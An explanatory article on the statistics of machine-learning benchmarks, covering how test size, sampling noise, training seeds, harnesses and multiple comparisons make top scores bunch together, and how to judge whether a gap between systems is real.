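# Why benchmark scores of competing algorithms bunch together and hide real differences

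## What does a benchmark compare, and why do scores bunch together?

A benchmark in machine learning is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare methods or models. In machine learning, a program derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Theory seldom settles which of two learning methods is better, so researchers run both on the same tasks and see which scores higher. Published claims of progress depend largely on such comparisons, and so do many decisions about which system to buy.

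Benchmark scores are often too close to show which algorithm is better. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks, had 173 entries when Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues analysed its ranking in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026). Two entries tied for the lead at 79.2%, and the analysis found that 500 tasks were too few to determine the order within a top group of 13. Scores were also close on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI systems on command-line tasks. The entries in places 5 to 13 all scored between 62% and 67%, according to the forum post *Terminal-Bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*.

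### How a benchmark result comes about

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) breaks a benchmark into four components: a learning problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a leaderboard (a public ranking by score). Its example is MNIST, where the problem is to recognise a handwritten digit in a small greyscale image and the metric is accuracy, the share of images a model gets right. Current methods reach about 99.87%.

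A researcher first runs a method on the training data to produce a model, a program whose many internal numbers the method has adjusted to fit the examples. The researcher chooses other settings, called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. To choose them, the researcher trains several models with different values and compares them on validation data, which are separate from the training data. The researcher should then run only the best model on the test data.

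This last separation keeps developers from tuning a method to the test items. The University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting*, a course handbook, describes a developer with 900 items for training and 100 for testing. An existing method gets 68% of the test items right and the developer's own method gets 64%. If the developer keeps adjusting a setting and rerunning the test until their method wins, it may have won only because the final setting happens to suit those 100 items.

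The score itself is an average. For a model *f*, and *n* test items *x* with correct answers *y*, Freiesleben and Zezulka write the measured error as

$$\hat{R}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where ℓ is the penalty for one answer. If the penalty is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, accuracy is 1 minus this average. What the researcher would like to know is the error over all items of the same kind, including those outside the test. The measured error is a fair estimate of it under three conditions: the test items played no part in building the model, they are independent draws from one unchanging source, and there are enough of them. Even then the estimate concerns this learning problem only. A claim about "image recognition" in general needs further argument.

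Chance also enters during the run. Training usually begins from random internal numbers and takes the examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so a different seed gives a somewhat different model and score. Systems built on language models can vary from run to run even after training. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that a system's single-run score moved by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked.

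A score also needs a baseline, the simpler or older method that researchers compare with a new one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the baseline as an experimental control, like the untreated group in a drug trial, and recommends tuning it as carefully as the new method.

Leaderboards add another difficulty because a model may have trained on the public questions. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of question answering on Thai law, splits its 1,670 items to address this. Its developers never publish the 500 items that decide the ranking, but they release another 498 selected by the same method and keep the rest in reserve. A model that scores much higher on the released items than on the secret ones has probably trained on the released ones.

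### The score belongs to a package

A benchmark compares whole packages, although papers credit the score to a method, such as a new training procedure. A method is an idea, so it can only be tested as part of a working program. Someone has to implement the method, choose the hyperparameters, and write the scoring script that turns the program's outputs into a number. The program often also includes heuristic add-ons, which are hand-designed steps around the method, such as training on mirrored copies of every image.

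*Are We Learning Yet?*, a 2021 review of 107 survey papers by Liao, Taori and colleagues, traces the reasoning from an algorithmic idea to a trained model, then to a test score, and finally to a claim of progress. The review includes cases in which the system being tested changed but the name of the method did not. One example is Trust Region Policy Optimization, an algorithm for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). On a simulated running task, the best of three implementations earned an average reward of nearly 2,000, while another earned 500.

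The scoring script can matter as much. Machine translation researchers use a score called BLEU, which depends on details such as how the script splits text into words and whether it ignores capital letters. Changing these details together can move the score by up to 1.8 points. Liao and colleagues looked up one translation leaderboard where 0.14 points separated first place from second.

When language models work through long tasks, their scores also depend on the harness, or scaffold, which is the software that assembles the text the model receives, carries out its tool calls, and decides when to retry or stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites results from SWE-bench Pro, another software benchmark, where six leading models spanned only 4.9 points under one common harness. One of the six, Claude Opus 4.5, went from 45.9% to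 55.4% when only its harness changed. The programming interface used to reach the model can also affect the score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* relays a report from the developer MiniMax of a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between two interfaces to the same model.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the model. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. They ran 8 models on 54 benchmarks, each model under two harnesses, and the spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses.

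The two findings can be reconciled because Shi and colleagues included small, cheap models alongside flagships, whereas Zhang and colleagues restrict their claim to models of similar strength. The spread between harnesses in the larger study was still 8.7 points on a scale of 100, more than the 4.9 points between the six leaders on SWE-bench Pro. This comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ, but it suggests that a change of harness can easily reorder closely ranked models at the top, where scores bunch, though it will not make a weak model strong. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page accordingly reports results for each combination of model and harness.

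### Five readings of one tie

In an invented example, a new method, A, and an established baseline, B, learn to name a bird's species from a photograph. Each names the species correctly for 160 of the 200 photographs in the test set, so both score 80%.

A and B may be equally good, in which case both would again get about 80% right on 100,000 new photographs. The tie is then correct, and a user can choose by price or speed.

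Scores can also bunch together because the test is too small. Suppose that A would get 83% of all such photographs right and B 78%. On a test of 200 photographs, they would average 166 and 156 correct answers, but chance in which photographs are picked typically shifts each count by five or six, so it would not be unusual for both to get 160. Real tests of this size are common. GPQA-Diamond, for example, has 198 difficult science questions. When Epoch AI ran a single model on it with different prompts and settings, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and even that spread was not statistically significant.

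Both methods may also have reached the highest score the test allows. If 40 of the 200 photographs have the wrong species label, a flawless bird expert scores 80%. A could then be far better than B on difficult birds without scoring higher. A larger test with the same proportion of wrong labels would not help either. Separating the two methods requires harder photographs with correct labels. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench watch for a related problem, tasks that have become too easy. For version 4.0, they removed two tasks that all the latest models solved in all five attempts.

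The parts that the packages share could account for most of their performance. Say both teams use the same program to cut the bird out of its background, and both spend weeks on tuning. Without the cropping and with default settings, A gets 71% and B 64%. Cropping removes the clutter that B handled badly, and the seven-point difference vanishes. An ablation, in which researchers take out one part and measure again, would bring it back. The two are equal for a user who will always crop, but the tie would mislead a researcher who wants to know which learning method copes better with clutter. Such add-ons can have a large effect on scores. Liao and colleagues cite a collection of small tricks that raised ResNet-50, an older image-recognition network, by four points on the ImageNet benchmark and put it ahead of newer designs.

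Finally, the task may not require the ability that distinguishes A. A's designers built it to detect small differences in bill shape, but the species in this test all differ in colour. Researchers can check for this problem by running a crude program that receives only the average colour of each photograph, which would score 78% here.

Graph learning methods are meant to use the links between items as well as the items' own features. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, gathered results from 885 papers and compared these methods with plain neural networks that ignore the links. In 57.3% of the papers that report on a dataset called Cornell, the highest-scoring plain network beats every graph method in the paper. This comparison slightly favors the plain networks, because Ritzert took their highest score from the whole literature. Even so, Cornell is a poor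 dataset for comparing ways of using links, because ignoring them hurts performance so little.

Several of these readings can hold at once. The 80% is the same under all of them.

### Gaps that the methods did not cause

The reverse error is to credit the algorithm for a gap in scores that has another cause. Suppose A scores 84% and B scores 80%, but A's developers tried 200 hyperparameter settings for A and one for B. The four-point gap may then be due mostly to the extra tuning.

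In reinforcement learning, the paper that introduced DrQ reported a gain of 82% over another algorithm but did not compare DrQ with the one it was built on, the dueling network from 2016. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026) makes that comparison and finds that DrQ's gain shrinks to 11%. With another implementation of DrQ, the order reverses and the dueling network comes out 15% ahead.

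Understated baselines seem to be widespread. Ritzert found that 67.1% of the graph-learning papers contain at least one result significantly below a value that another paper had already reported for the same method. That figure may overstate the problem, because one weak entry in a large table is enough to count a paper, and the automated collection may have matched results from slightly different test procedures. On the worst dataset, 29.6% of individual results were significantly below an earlier published value. The size of the shortfall is more troubling, because in 38.5% of cases the better published value would have closed at least half the gap between the baseline and the best result on record.

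Using information that the rules forbid can also create a gap between scores. MassSpecGym is a benchmark for identifying molecules from their mass spectra, the patterns of fragment weights that a laboratory instrument records. In one of its tasks, the program must pick the right molecule from a list of candidates without knowing the chemical formula. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues, 2026) shows how much knowing the formula helps. Random guessing finds the right molecule 0.43% of the time, while random guessing among only the candidates with the correct formula finds it 12.98% of the time, a thirtyfold improvement without any learning. Of 26 papers that reported results on the benchmark in its first year, at least 18 had some evaluation problem, though not always this one.

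### Races and experiments

The worry predates modern machine learning. *Testing Heuristics: We Have It All Wrong* (J. N. Hooker, 1995) compared most experiments on heuristic algorithms to track meets. These algorithms are search procedures for problems on which analysis alone often fails to predict performance. A researcher has an idea, builds the fastest program they can around it, and races it against established programs on standard problems.

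Hooker called this competitive testing. He thought its main fault was that it shows which algorithm is faster but not why. Researchers put every clever technique they know into each algorithm, and afterwards nobody can tell which technique made the difference. He compared this to structural engineers learning only from contests between complete bridges. He also saw no fair way to decide how much to tune a rival's program.

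He was also concerned about the standard problems, which mostly enter the literature through papers whose algorithm solved them well. A new algorithm with different strengths therefore starts at a disadvantage. This selection would itself make scores bunch together, since the algorithms that survive it are good at the same things.

Hooker wanted controlled experiments instead. One of his examples uses the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether a list of variables can be set to true or false so that every formula in a given set holds. Many programs for it pick a variable, try one value and then the other, and simplify the formulas each time. To find out why some rules for picking the variable work better than others, Hooker and a colleague put different rules into plain programs that were otherwise identical. The results contradicted the predictions of one explanation, that good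 rules lead to subproblems likely to have a solution, but agreed with those of another, that good rules simplify the remaining problem as much as possible. The plain programs were slower than some in the literature, so the study would have contributed nothing if judged on speed alone. Hooker still saw a use for benchmarks, but only for testing finished products.

Competitive testing has a better record than his paper might suggest. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, which grants most of the usual complaints, notes that rankings of image-recognition models carry over from one dataset to another even though the scores do not. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on ImageNot, a deliberately messy collection that resembles ImageNet only in size, the designs ranked in the same order. This is evidence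 that competitive testing can find the better method. But those designs span years of rapid improvement, so their stable order is little help in choosing among 13 entries at the top of SWE-bench Verified. The stability also doesn't extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking of language models, where adding a few weak models can change the order of the leaders.

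## How large must a gap be before it means anything?

A gap between two scores is evidence of a real difference only if it is large compared with the gaps that chance alone would produce. Researchers usually judge this by the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score or in a difference between scores. Suppose systems A and B answer the same 1,000 test items, and A gets 80% right while B gets 83%. B may be better, or the test may happen to include more of the items that B can answer.

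### The standard error of one score

Treat the 1,000 items as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar items, and let *p* be the share of the whole pool that A would get right. On one randomly drawn item, A scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 with probability 1 − *p*, so its average score is *p*. The variance is the average squared distance from that average:

$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$$

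Variances of independent items add up, so the number of right answers among *n* items has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Accuracy is that number divided by *n*, which divides the variance by *n*². The standard error is the square root of the result:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Nobody knows *p*, so researchers use the observed accuracy instead. This gives a standard error of 1.26 percentage points for A and 1.19 for B. About 95% of chance errors are smaller than 1.96 standard errors, so A's 95% confidence interval runs from 77.5% to 82.5%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, because *n* is under a square root. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the leading score of 79.2% has a standard error of 1.8 points.

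The formula assumes independent items, and many benchmarks break that assumption. The 2,500 questions in MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, are 250 problems, each written in several languages. A model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German too, so the test provides less information than 2,500 separate problems would. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) corrects for this by adding a term for how much scores rise and fall together within each group of related questions. On real model results, the correction raised the standard error on MGSM from 0.86 to 1.62 points. It tripled the standard error on DROP, which asks many questions about each reading passage.

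On very small tests, the standard error formula can understate uncertainty. If a system gets all 20 items right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the system's true accuracy were certainly 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks and found that on 100 items, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 84% to 100% for a perfect score on 20 items. With 1,000 items, the two methods give almost the same interval.

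### The standard error of a gap

If A and B had taken separate tests, their chance errors would be independent and the variances would add. The standard error of the gap would be √(1.26² + 1.19²), or 1.74 points. Dividing the 3-point gap by this gives a *z* of 1.7. By convention, a gap is significant at the 5% level if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because two equally good systems would produce a gap that large in only 5% of tests. They would produce a gap of 3 points or more about 8% of the time, so this gap would not be significant.

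But A and B were tested on the same items, and an item that is hard for one system is usually hard for the other. An unlucky draw of hard items would lower both scores and barely change the gap. A paired comparison uses this by comparing the systems item by item. Suppose both systems solve 750 of the items and neither solves 120. Only A solves another 50, and only B solves the remaining 80.

Give each item the value +1 if only B solves it, −1 if only A does, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the gap, 0.03. Let *q*<sub>A</sub> be the share of items that only A solves (0.05) and *q*<sub>B</sub> the share that only B solves (0.08). The variance of the values is their mean square minus the square of their mean, so

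$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{q_A+q_B-(q_B-q_A)^2}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.1291}{1000}}\approx 1.14\text{ points}$$

Now *z* is 2.6, and two equal systems would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that this calculation agrees closely with the sign test, an older method whose logic is easier to see. If A and B were equally good, each of the 130 items on which they disagree would be a coin toss. B would win 65 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 5.7, but it won 80.

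The improvement comes entirely from how often the systems agree. If A's successes had been unrelated to B's, A alone would have succeeded on about 136 items and B alone on about 166. B would still lead by 30 items, but the paired standard error would be 1.74 points, the same as the unpaired one. Someone who sees only the totals, 80% and 83%, can't tell which case applies. Wang's rule of thumb for that situation, based on comparisons of many pairs of language models, is that the paired standard error of a gap between two similar models is roughly the standard error of one model's score. Here that gives about 1.26 points, not far from the correct 1.14.

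Comparing error bars by eye is less reliable. B's interval runs from 80.7% to 85.3% and overlaps A's by almost two points, yet the gap between them is clearly significant in a paired comparison.

### The smallest gap a test would usually reveal

A significance test limits false alarms, but it may also miss real differences. If B's true lead were exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance would push the observed lead below the threshold about half the time. To find a real difference 80% of the time, a test needs the true gap to be another 0.84 standard errors higher. The minimum detectable effect is therefore

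$$\mathrm{MDE}=(1.96+0.84)\times\mathrm{SE}\approx 2.8\times\mathrm{SE}$$

For A and B, the two kinds of comparison give:

| | Unpaired | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 1.74 points | 1.14 points |
| *z* for the observed 3 points | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 95% interval for B's lead | −0.4 to 6.4 points | 0.8 to 5.2 points |
| Minimum detectable effect | 4.9 points | 3.2 points |
| Items needed to detect 3 points | about 2,630 | about 1,130 |

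The observed 3-point gap is significant in the paired comparison even though it is slightly below the minimum detectable effect. This is possible because a test of this size would still detect a true 3-point lead about 75% of the time. Under somewhat different assumptions, Miller reaches a similar figure of 969 independent items for a new benchmark to detect a 3-point gap. Detecting a 1-point gap takes nine times as many items.

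Tests that are too small also exaggerate the differences that reach significance. On these 1,000 items, an observed lead must exceed 2.2 points to be significant. If B's true lead were 1 point, any significant result in B's favor would be more than double the true lead.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined 40 comparisons between five models on four benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and computed how many items each would need to detect a gap of the displayed size 80% of the time. Eleven of the comparisons had too few items. These included all the comparisons with gaps of 2 points or less, while every comparison with a gap above 5 points had enough.

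Whether a small gap counts as significant can depend on the test used. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of 10,042 sentence-completion items, the model Gemma-7B led Llama-3-8B by 0.46 points. Gemma solved 295 items that Llama missed, and Llama solved 249 that Gemma missed. The standard large-sample test gives a probability of 4.9% for a gap this big between equal models, just below the usual 5% threshold for significance. An exact calculation with the same 544 disagreements gives 5.4%, just above it. The evidence is weak whichever test is right, because the gap would have failed both if a single one of those items had gone to Llama instead of Gemma. Kotawala calculates that detecting such a gap reliably would take about 20,000 items, twice as many as HellaSwag has.

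Even a large benchmark can be too small if its items are related. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Kotawala examined the nine gaps between neighboring models in the top ten of one leaderboard. Four were too small to detect reliably when the questions were treated as independent, and six were too small after a correction for similarities among questions in the same subject. The models in fourth and fifth place were 6.6 points apart, a gap that 433 independent questions would have been enough to detect. But much of that lead came from particular subjects, so the correction raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark contains. The correction is appropriate for a claim about subjects in general, of which these 14 are a sample, but too strict for a claim about these 14 alone.

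### Items, answers and training runs

Chance affects a score through the choice of questions, but also because language models answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next. Wang calls the first source data noise and the second prediction noise. Asking each question many times and averaging the results removes prediction noise but not data noise.

A score that stays the same on every rerun may still be unreliable. Wang describes two models that each give the same answers every time to 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Rerunning the test would always reproduce the 2-point gap, but a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse it, because the standard error of each score is 5 points.

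Wang found that in paired comparisons, the noise from sampling answers is usually larger than the noise from the choice of problems. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to the choice of problems was typically less than half the one due to sampled answers. Averaging over several answers per problem can therefore help a great deal. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% need a gap of about 11 points to differ significantly in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps less under Miller's assumptions, which attribute more of the noise to the choice of problems. On a test of 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond, ten answers per question lower the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

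Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, as an easier way to reduce noise in the scores. At temperature zero, a model that would get a question right 60% of the time may always get it right, and one that would get it right 40% of the time may never do so. This moves the randomness from the answers into the differences between questions, where averaging repeated answers can't remove it.

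Averaging also changes what is being compared. Wang gives the example of two models, one with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and the other with a 90% chance. Their average scores differ by 30 percentage points, but if each model answered every question many times and submitted its most common answer, both would score 100%.

Training adds a third source of noise. When a claim is about a training method and not one finished model, researchers need to know how much the score changes when they repeat the training with a new seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared training recipes on a 1,000-item benchmark with a sampling error of ±3.4 points. Retraining one recipe several times, with only the seed changed, made the scores vary by about twice that much. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), benchmark scores of models with 1.3 billion parameters varied greatly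 over eight seeds, even when every run used the training data in the same order.

For two methods, tested on *n* items with *K* answers per item and *S* training runs of each method, the three sources combine roughly as

$$\mathrm{SE}^2\approx\frac{V_{\text{items}}}{n}+\frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{nKS}+\frac{V_{\text{training}}}{S}$$

where each *V* is the variance that one source contributes to the gap. More items do nothing for the last term. Suppose that A's and B's scores each vary by about 1 point between training runs, and that the researchers trained each method once. The standard error of the gap then rises from 1.14 to about 1.8 points, and *z* falls from 2.6 to about 1.7. The result still shows that this copy of B beats this copy of A, but it is no longer good evidence that B's training method is better.

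Random variation between training runs is most likely to obscure small effects. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether models benefit from training on artificial symbol sequences before they see ordinary text. On a grammar benchmark called BLiMP, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across three random seeds, so a single run could have suggested either harm or benefit. The gains on two other benchmarks were larger and appeared with all three seeds. Repeated runs can also provide convincing evidence of a gap. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web pages for training, with five runs of each. The averages on its main score were 0.154 and 0.142, and the worst run of the better method beat the best run of the other.

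Few groups can afford five training runs of a large model. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes a cheaper estimate based on how much the score changes between the last few versions of the model saved during a single run. But those versions share a starting point and most of their training, and they are all scored on the same test items.

### Ten runs on thirty problems

This noise has badly affected research on mathematical reasoning. Many groups used reinforcement learning to further train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small open model, and reported higher scores on AIME'24, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. One more correct answer on that test adds 3.3 points.

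Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, first tested nine models 20 times each with different seeds. The models did not change between runs, so the seeds affected only which answers the models happened to produce. The team then compared a larger set of models, using the same software for all of them and suitable settings for each. They averaged every score on the AIME sets over ten runs.

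The original model scored 28.7% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. Nine models derived from it had standard deviations between 3.3 and 7.7 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, no model in this group had a standard deviation above 1.9 points. A developer who ran AIME'24 once could find a gain of five points or more without having improved the model.

Most of the reported gains shrank or disappeared. The three Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15%, scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, none significantly above the original. DeepScaleR was the exception, scoring 37.0%, 8.3 points above the original. Averaging over ten runs reduces the standard error of that lead to about 2.6 points, so it is unlikely to come from lucky answers.

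Ten runs don't rule out an effect from the choice of the 30 problems, though. A method could suit these problems by chance, or its developers could have made choices that favored them. The best check is a new set of problems, and the team also used AIME'25, the next year's competition. DeepScaleR led by 8.0 points there as well. Another model, II-Thought, led by 3.3 points on the first set and 1.7 on the second, well within the noise.

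The team also found that the same model's AIME'24 score could differ by up to 8 points between computer clusters. Some of that spread is probably chance, since even averages of ten runs would differ by a few points. One model scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another, but this is weaker evidence because each score is an average of only three runs, and chance could explain the gap.

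### Error bars that are too small

Researchers often use a language model to judge answers when no answer key exists, such as when testing whether a reply is safe. The usual standard error then reflects the number of items but not the choice of judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had several judges score the same answers with differently worded instructions. In tests of safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included the choice of judge and wording, so the correct error bars were two to three times as wide.

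Collecting more data makes this problem worse. A strict judge stays strict however many answers it grades, so a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of that judge's average verdict. Messing showed this with conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models answered better. The target was the average verdict of three judge models, each using five versions of the instructions. With 100 conversations, 95% intervals based on one judge and one version contained the target about as often as they should. With 2,000 conversations, they contained it only 78% of the time.

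The size of the error depends on the task. On MMLU, where answers are checked against a key, prompt wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance, and the choice of questions accounted for most of the rest. On the safety benchmark, differences between judges accounted for 43.8%.

Some leaderboards leave out even the noise from the choice of items. The published error bars for Terminal-Bench 2.0 reflect only how much scores vary when a model repeats the same 89 tasks. Messing compared 17 models on it, and four of the 16 gaps between neighbors are clear by those error bars. Once the error bars also cover the choice of tasks and of harness, all 16 pairs overlap. As with A and B above, overlap does not prove that a gap is due to chance. A company that has already chosen its harness can ignore the uncertainty from that choice, but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, because its own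 work will consist of different ones.

### Many comparisons

The 5% level limits false alarms in a single test, but researchers rarely run just one. Suppose a team tries 19 variants of a training method, as it might when comparing 20 ways of training a model on human preferences, and tests each variant against the original. None of them has any real effect. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of wrongly declaring an improvement, the chance of at least one false winner is

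$$1-0.95^{19}\approx 62\%$$

A two-sided test splits its 5% error rate between false winners and false losers, which lowers the chance of at least one false winner among 19 variants to about 38%. Testing the variants against one shared baseline usually lowers it further, because the comparisons are not fully independent. Even so, if each comparison has a standard error of 1.14 points, as for A and B, the top scorer among 19 variants with no real advantage will appear to beat the baseline by about 2 points on average.

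The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 19 tests, each must reach the 0.26% level, which requires a *z* of about 3.0 instead of 1.96. The chance of at least one false alarm is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it cannot exceed 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. B's lead over A, with its *z* of 2.6, passes as a single planned comparison but would fail if B were the best of 19 variants.

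This protection makes real differences harder to find. In the paired example, the minimum detectable effect would rise from 3.2 to 4.4 points. Kotawala applied the correction to the 40 comparisons from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The threshold for *z* rose to 3.23, each comparison needed about twice as many items, and the number of gaps too small to detect reliably went from 11 to 14.

The correction works only if it counts every test, including unpublished ones. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena and published only the best score. Messing estimates that, with the number of human votes a new model typically has at launch, choosing the best of 27 equally good variants adds about 10 points on the site's Elo rating scale by luck alone. The gain would be about 41 points if one judge model with one set of instructions replaced the voters, because more votes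 average out differences among voters but don't remove the quirks of a single judge.

### A gap that is not significant is not a tie

A non-significant difference does not show that two algorithms are equally good, though people often summarize it that way. In the unpaired comparison of A and B, the *z* of 1.7 is not significant, but the interval for B's lead runs from −0.4 to 6.4 points, so the data are compatible with both no difference and a lead of 6 points. The paired comparison, which uses the same answers, shows a difference.

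A report of "no difference" should include the largest difference the test could have missed. Kaplan (2026) includes such limits in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* when testing whether further training has changed a model's behavior. Kaplan also checks the error bars directly by comparing two separate samples of answers from the same unchanged model, since any difference between them must be noise.

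To show that two systems are practically equal, researchers must decide beforehand which differences are too small to matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that range. This can take more data than finding a difference. Suppose a difference under 1 point is unimportant and two systems disagree on 13% of items, as A and B do. Even if their scores were equal, the test would need about 5,000 items for the 95% interval to fit between −1 and +1.

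By this standard, the reruns on AIME'24 do not show that the Open-RS models failed to improve. The best of them scored 2.6 points higher than the original, with a 95% interval from about −3 to +8 points for these 30 problems. A gain of 5 points is still possible, though a gain of 10 is hard to reconcile with these results.

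## When has a benchmark stopped separating the best systems?

As the best systems improve and their scores approach the highest a benchmark allows in practice, the benchmark can lose its discriminative power, meaning its ability to separate systems that really differ. This loss is called saturation. Top scores can also bunch together well below that maximum, which a study of 60 language-model benchmarks calls stagnation.

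The study's data include an example of each. On MATH-500, the five best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, so there was almost nothing left to gain. On LiveBench, whose developers keep adding new questions so that models cannot have trained on them, the five best all scored about 79%, within 1.1 points of each other. Stagnation is harder to interpret. The models may all lack the same ability, or errors in the benchmark may limit scores to about 80%, as with the 40 mislabelled bird photographs. OpenAI found such errors in SWE-bench Verified, where some tests reject correct solutions.

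### A saturation index

To compare benchmarks, the study computes an index from the best score, *p*<sub>1</sub>, the fifth-best score, *p*<sub>5</sub>, and the number of test items, *n*. It starts with the standard error of the gap between the two scores:

$$\mathrm{SE}_\Delta=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_5(1-p_5)}{n^{\alpha}}}$$

This is the unpaired formula for two scores, except that an "effective" test size, *n* to the power α, replaces *n*. Using a power below 1 assumes that the items are partly redundant. The study uses α = 0.5, so the 500 problems of MATH-500 count as only about 22. With top scores of 99.2% and 98.2%, the standard error is 3.4 points.

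The next step divides the gap by its standard error, which gives the normalised range *R*. The index then turns *R* into a number between 0 and 1:

$$R=\frac{p_1-p_5}{\mathrm{SE}_\Delta}\approx\frac{1.0}{3.4}\approx 0.30,\qquad S=e^{-R^2}\approx 0.92$$

*S* is 1 if the five best models tie, and it falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. The study calls saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9, so MATH-500 is in the top category.

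That verdict depends heavily on α. With α = 1, all 500 problems count in full and the standard error shrinks to 0.72 points. *R* rises to about 1.4 and the index falls to 0.14, which would count as low saturation in the study. But the models are no easier to tell apart. A gap of 1.4 standard errors is still below the usual threshold of 1.96. It is also unremarkable for five models. If five equally good models each took a separate test of this size, chance alone would put the first about 1.6 standard errors ahead of the fifth on average.

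A paired comparison would not establish a real difference either. If each score came from a single attempt, the leader solved 496 problems and the fifth-placed model solved 491. At best for the leader, it solved the same 491 problems and five more. Even then, if two equally good models disagreed on five problems, the same model would solve all five about 6% of the time.

"Very high" is therefore a fair description of MATH-500, but α = 0.5 severely discounts the number of questions. Miller's correction for related questions in MGSM implies that the benchmark's 2,500 questions carry about as much information as 700 independent ones, which corresponds to an α of about 0.84. With α = 0.5, they would count as only 50.

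Recomputing the index for the five benchmarks that the study presents as examples shows how much hangs on the choice:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Gap in ordinary standard errors | Index, α = 0.5 | Index, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 1.4 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 2.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
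| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 4.2 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 8.7 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

Neither setting of α matches the usual test of significance. With α = 1, a gap of 1.96 standard errors gives an index of 0.02, so a benchmark can have "low" saturation while its top five models are statistically tied. With α = 0.5, LiveCodeBench counts as highly saturated although its first and fifth models are 2.9 ordinary standard errors apart. Both settings rank these five benchmarks in the same order, so the index is more useful for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether one still separates the best systems. The gap in standard errors is easier to interpret than the saturation label when making that decision.

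### What sixty benchmarks have in common

With α = 0.5, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly or very highly saturated, 14 of them very highly. The researchers then looked for properties that distinguish the saturated benchmarks from the rest.

Older benchmarks were saturated somewhat more often. The share was 42.9% among those released in the previous two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age and test size had the most consistent effects in a regression that included the other properties. Benchmarks with more citations had higher indices, but the difference was not significant once the researchers accounted for age.

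Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the standard error in the index's formula shrinks as the number of items, *n*, grows. Suppose the best model on a benchmark scores 82% and the fifth 78%. The index is 0.89 with 500 items and 0.61 with 10,000. Small tests do separate models poorly, but the finding does not show that large tests keep the models' scores further apart. Mistakes in the recorded sizes also affect the index. The study lists GPQA-Diamond with 564 questions, but the benchmark has 198. The correct number would raise its index from about 0.80 to 0.88, which would not change its category.

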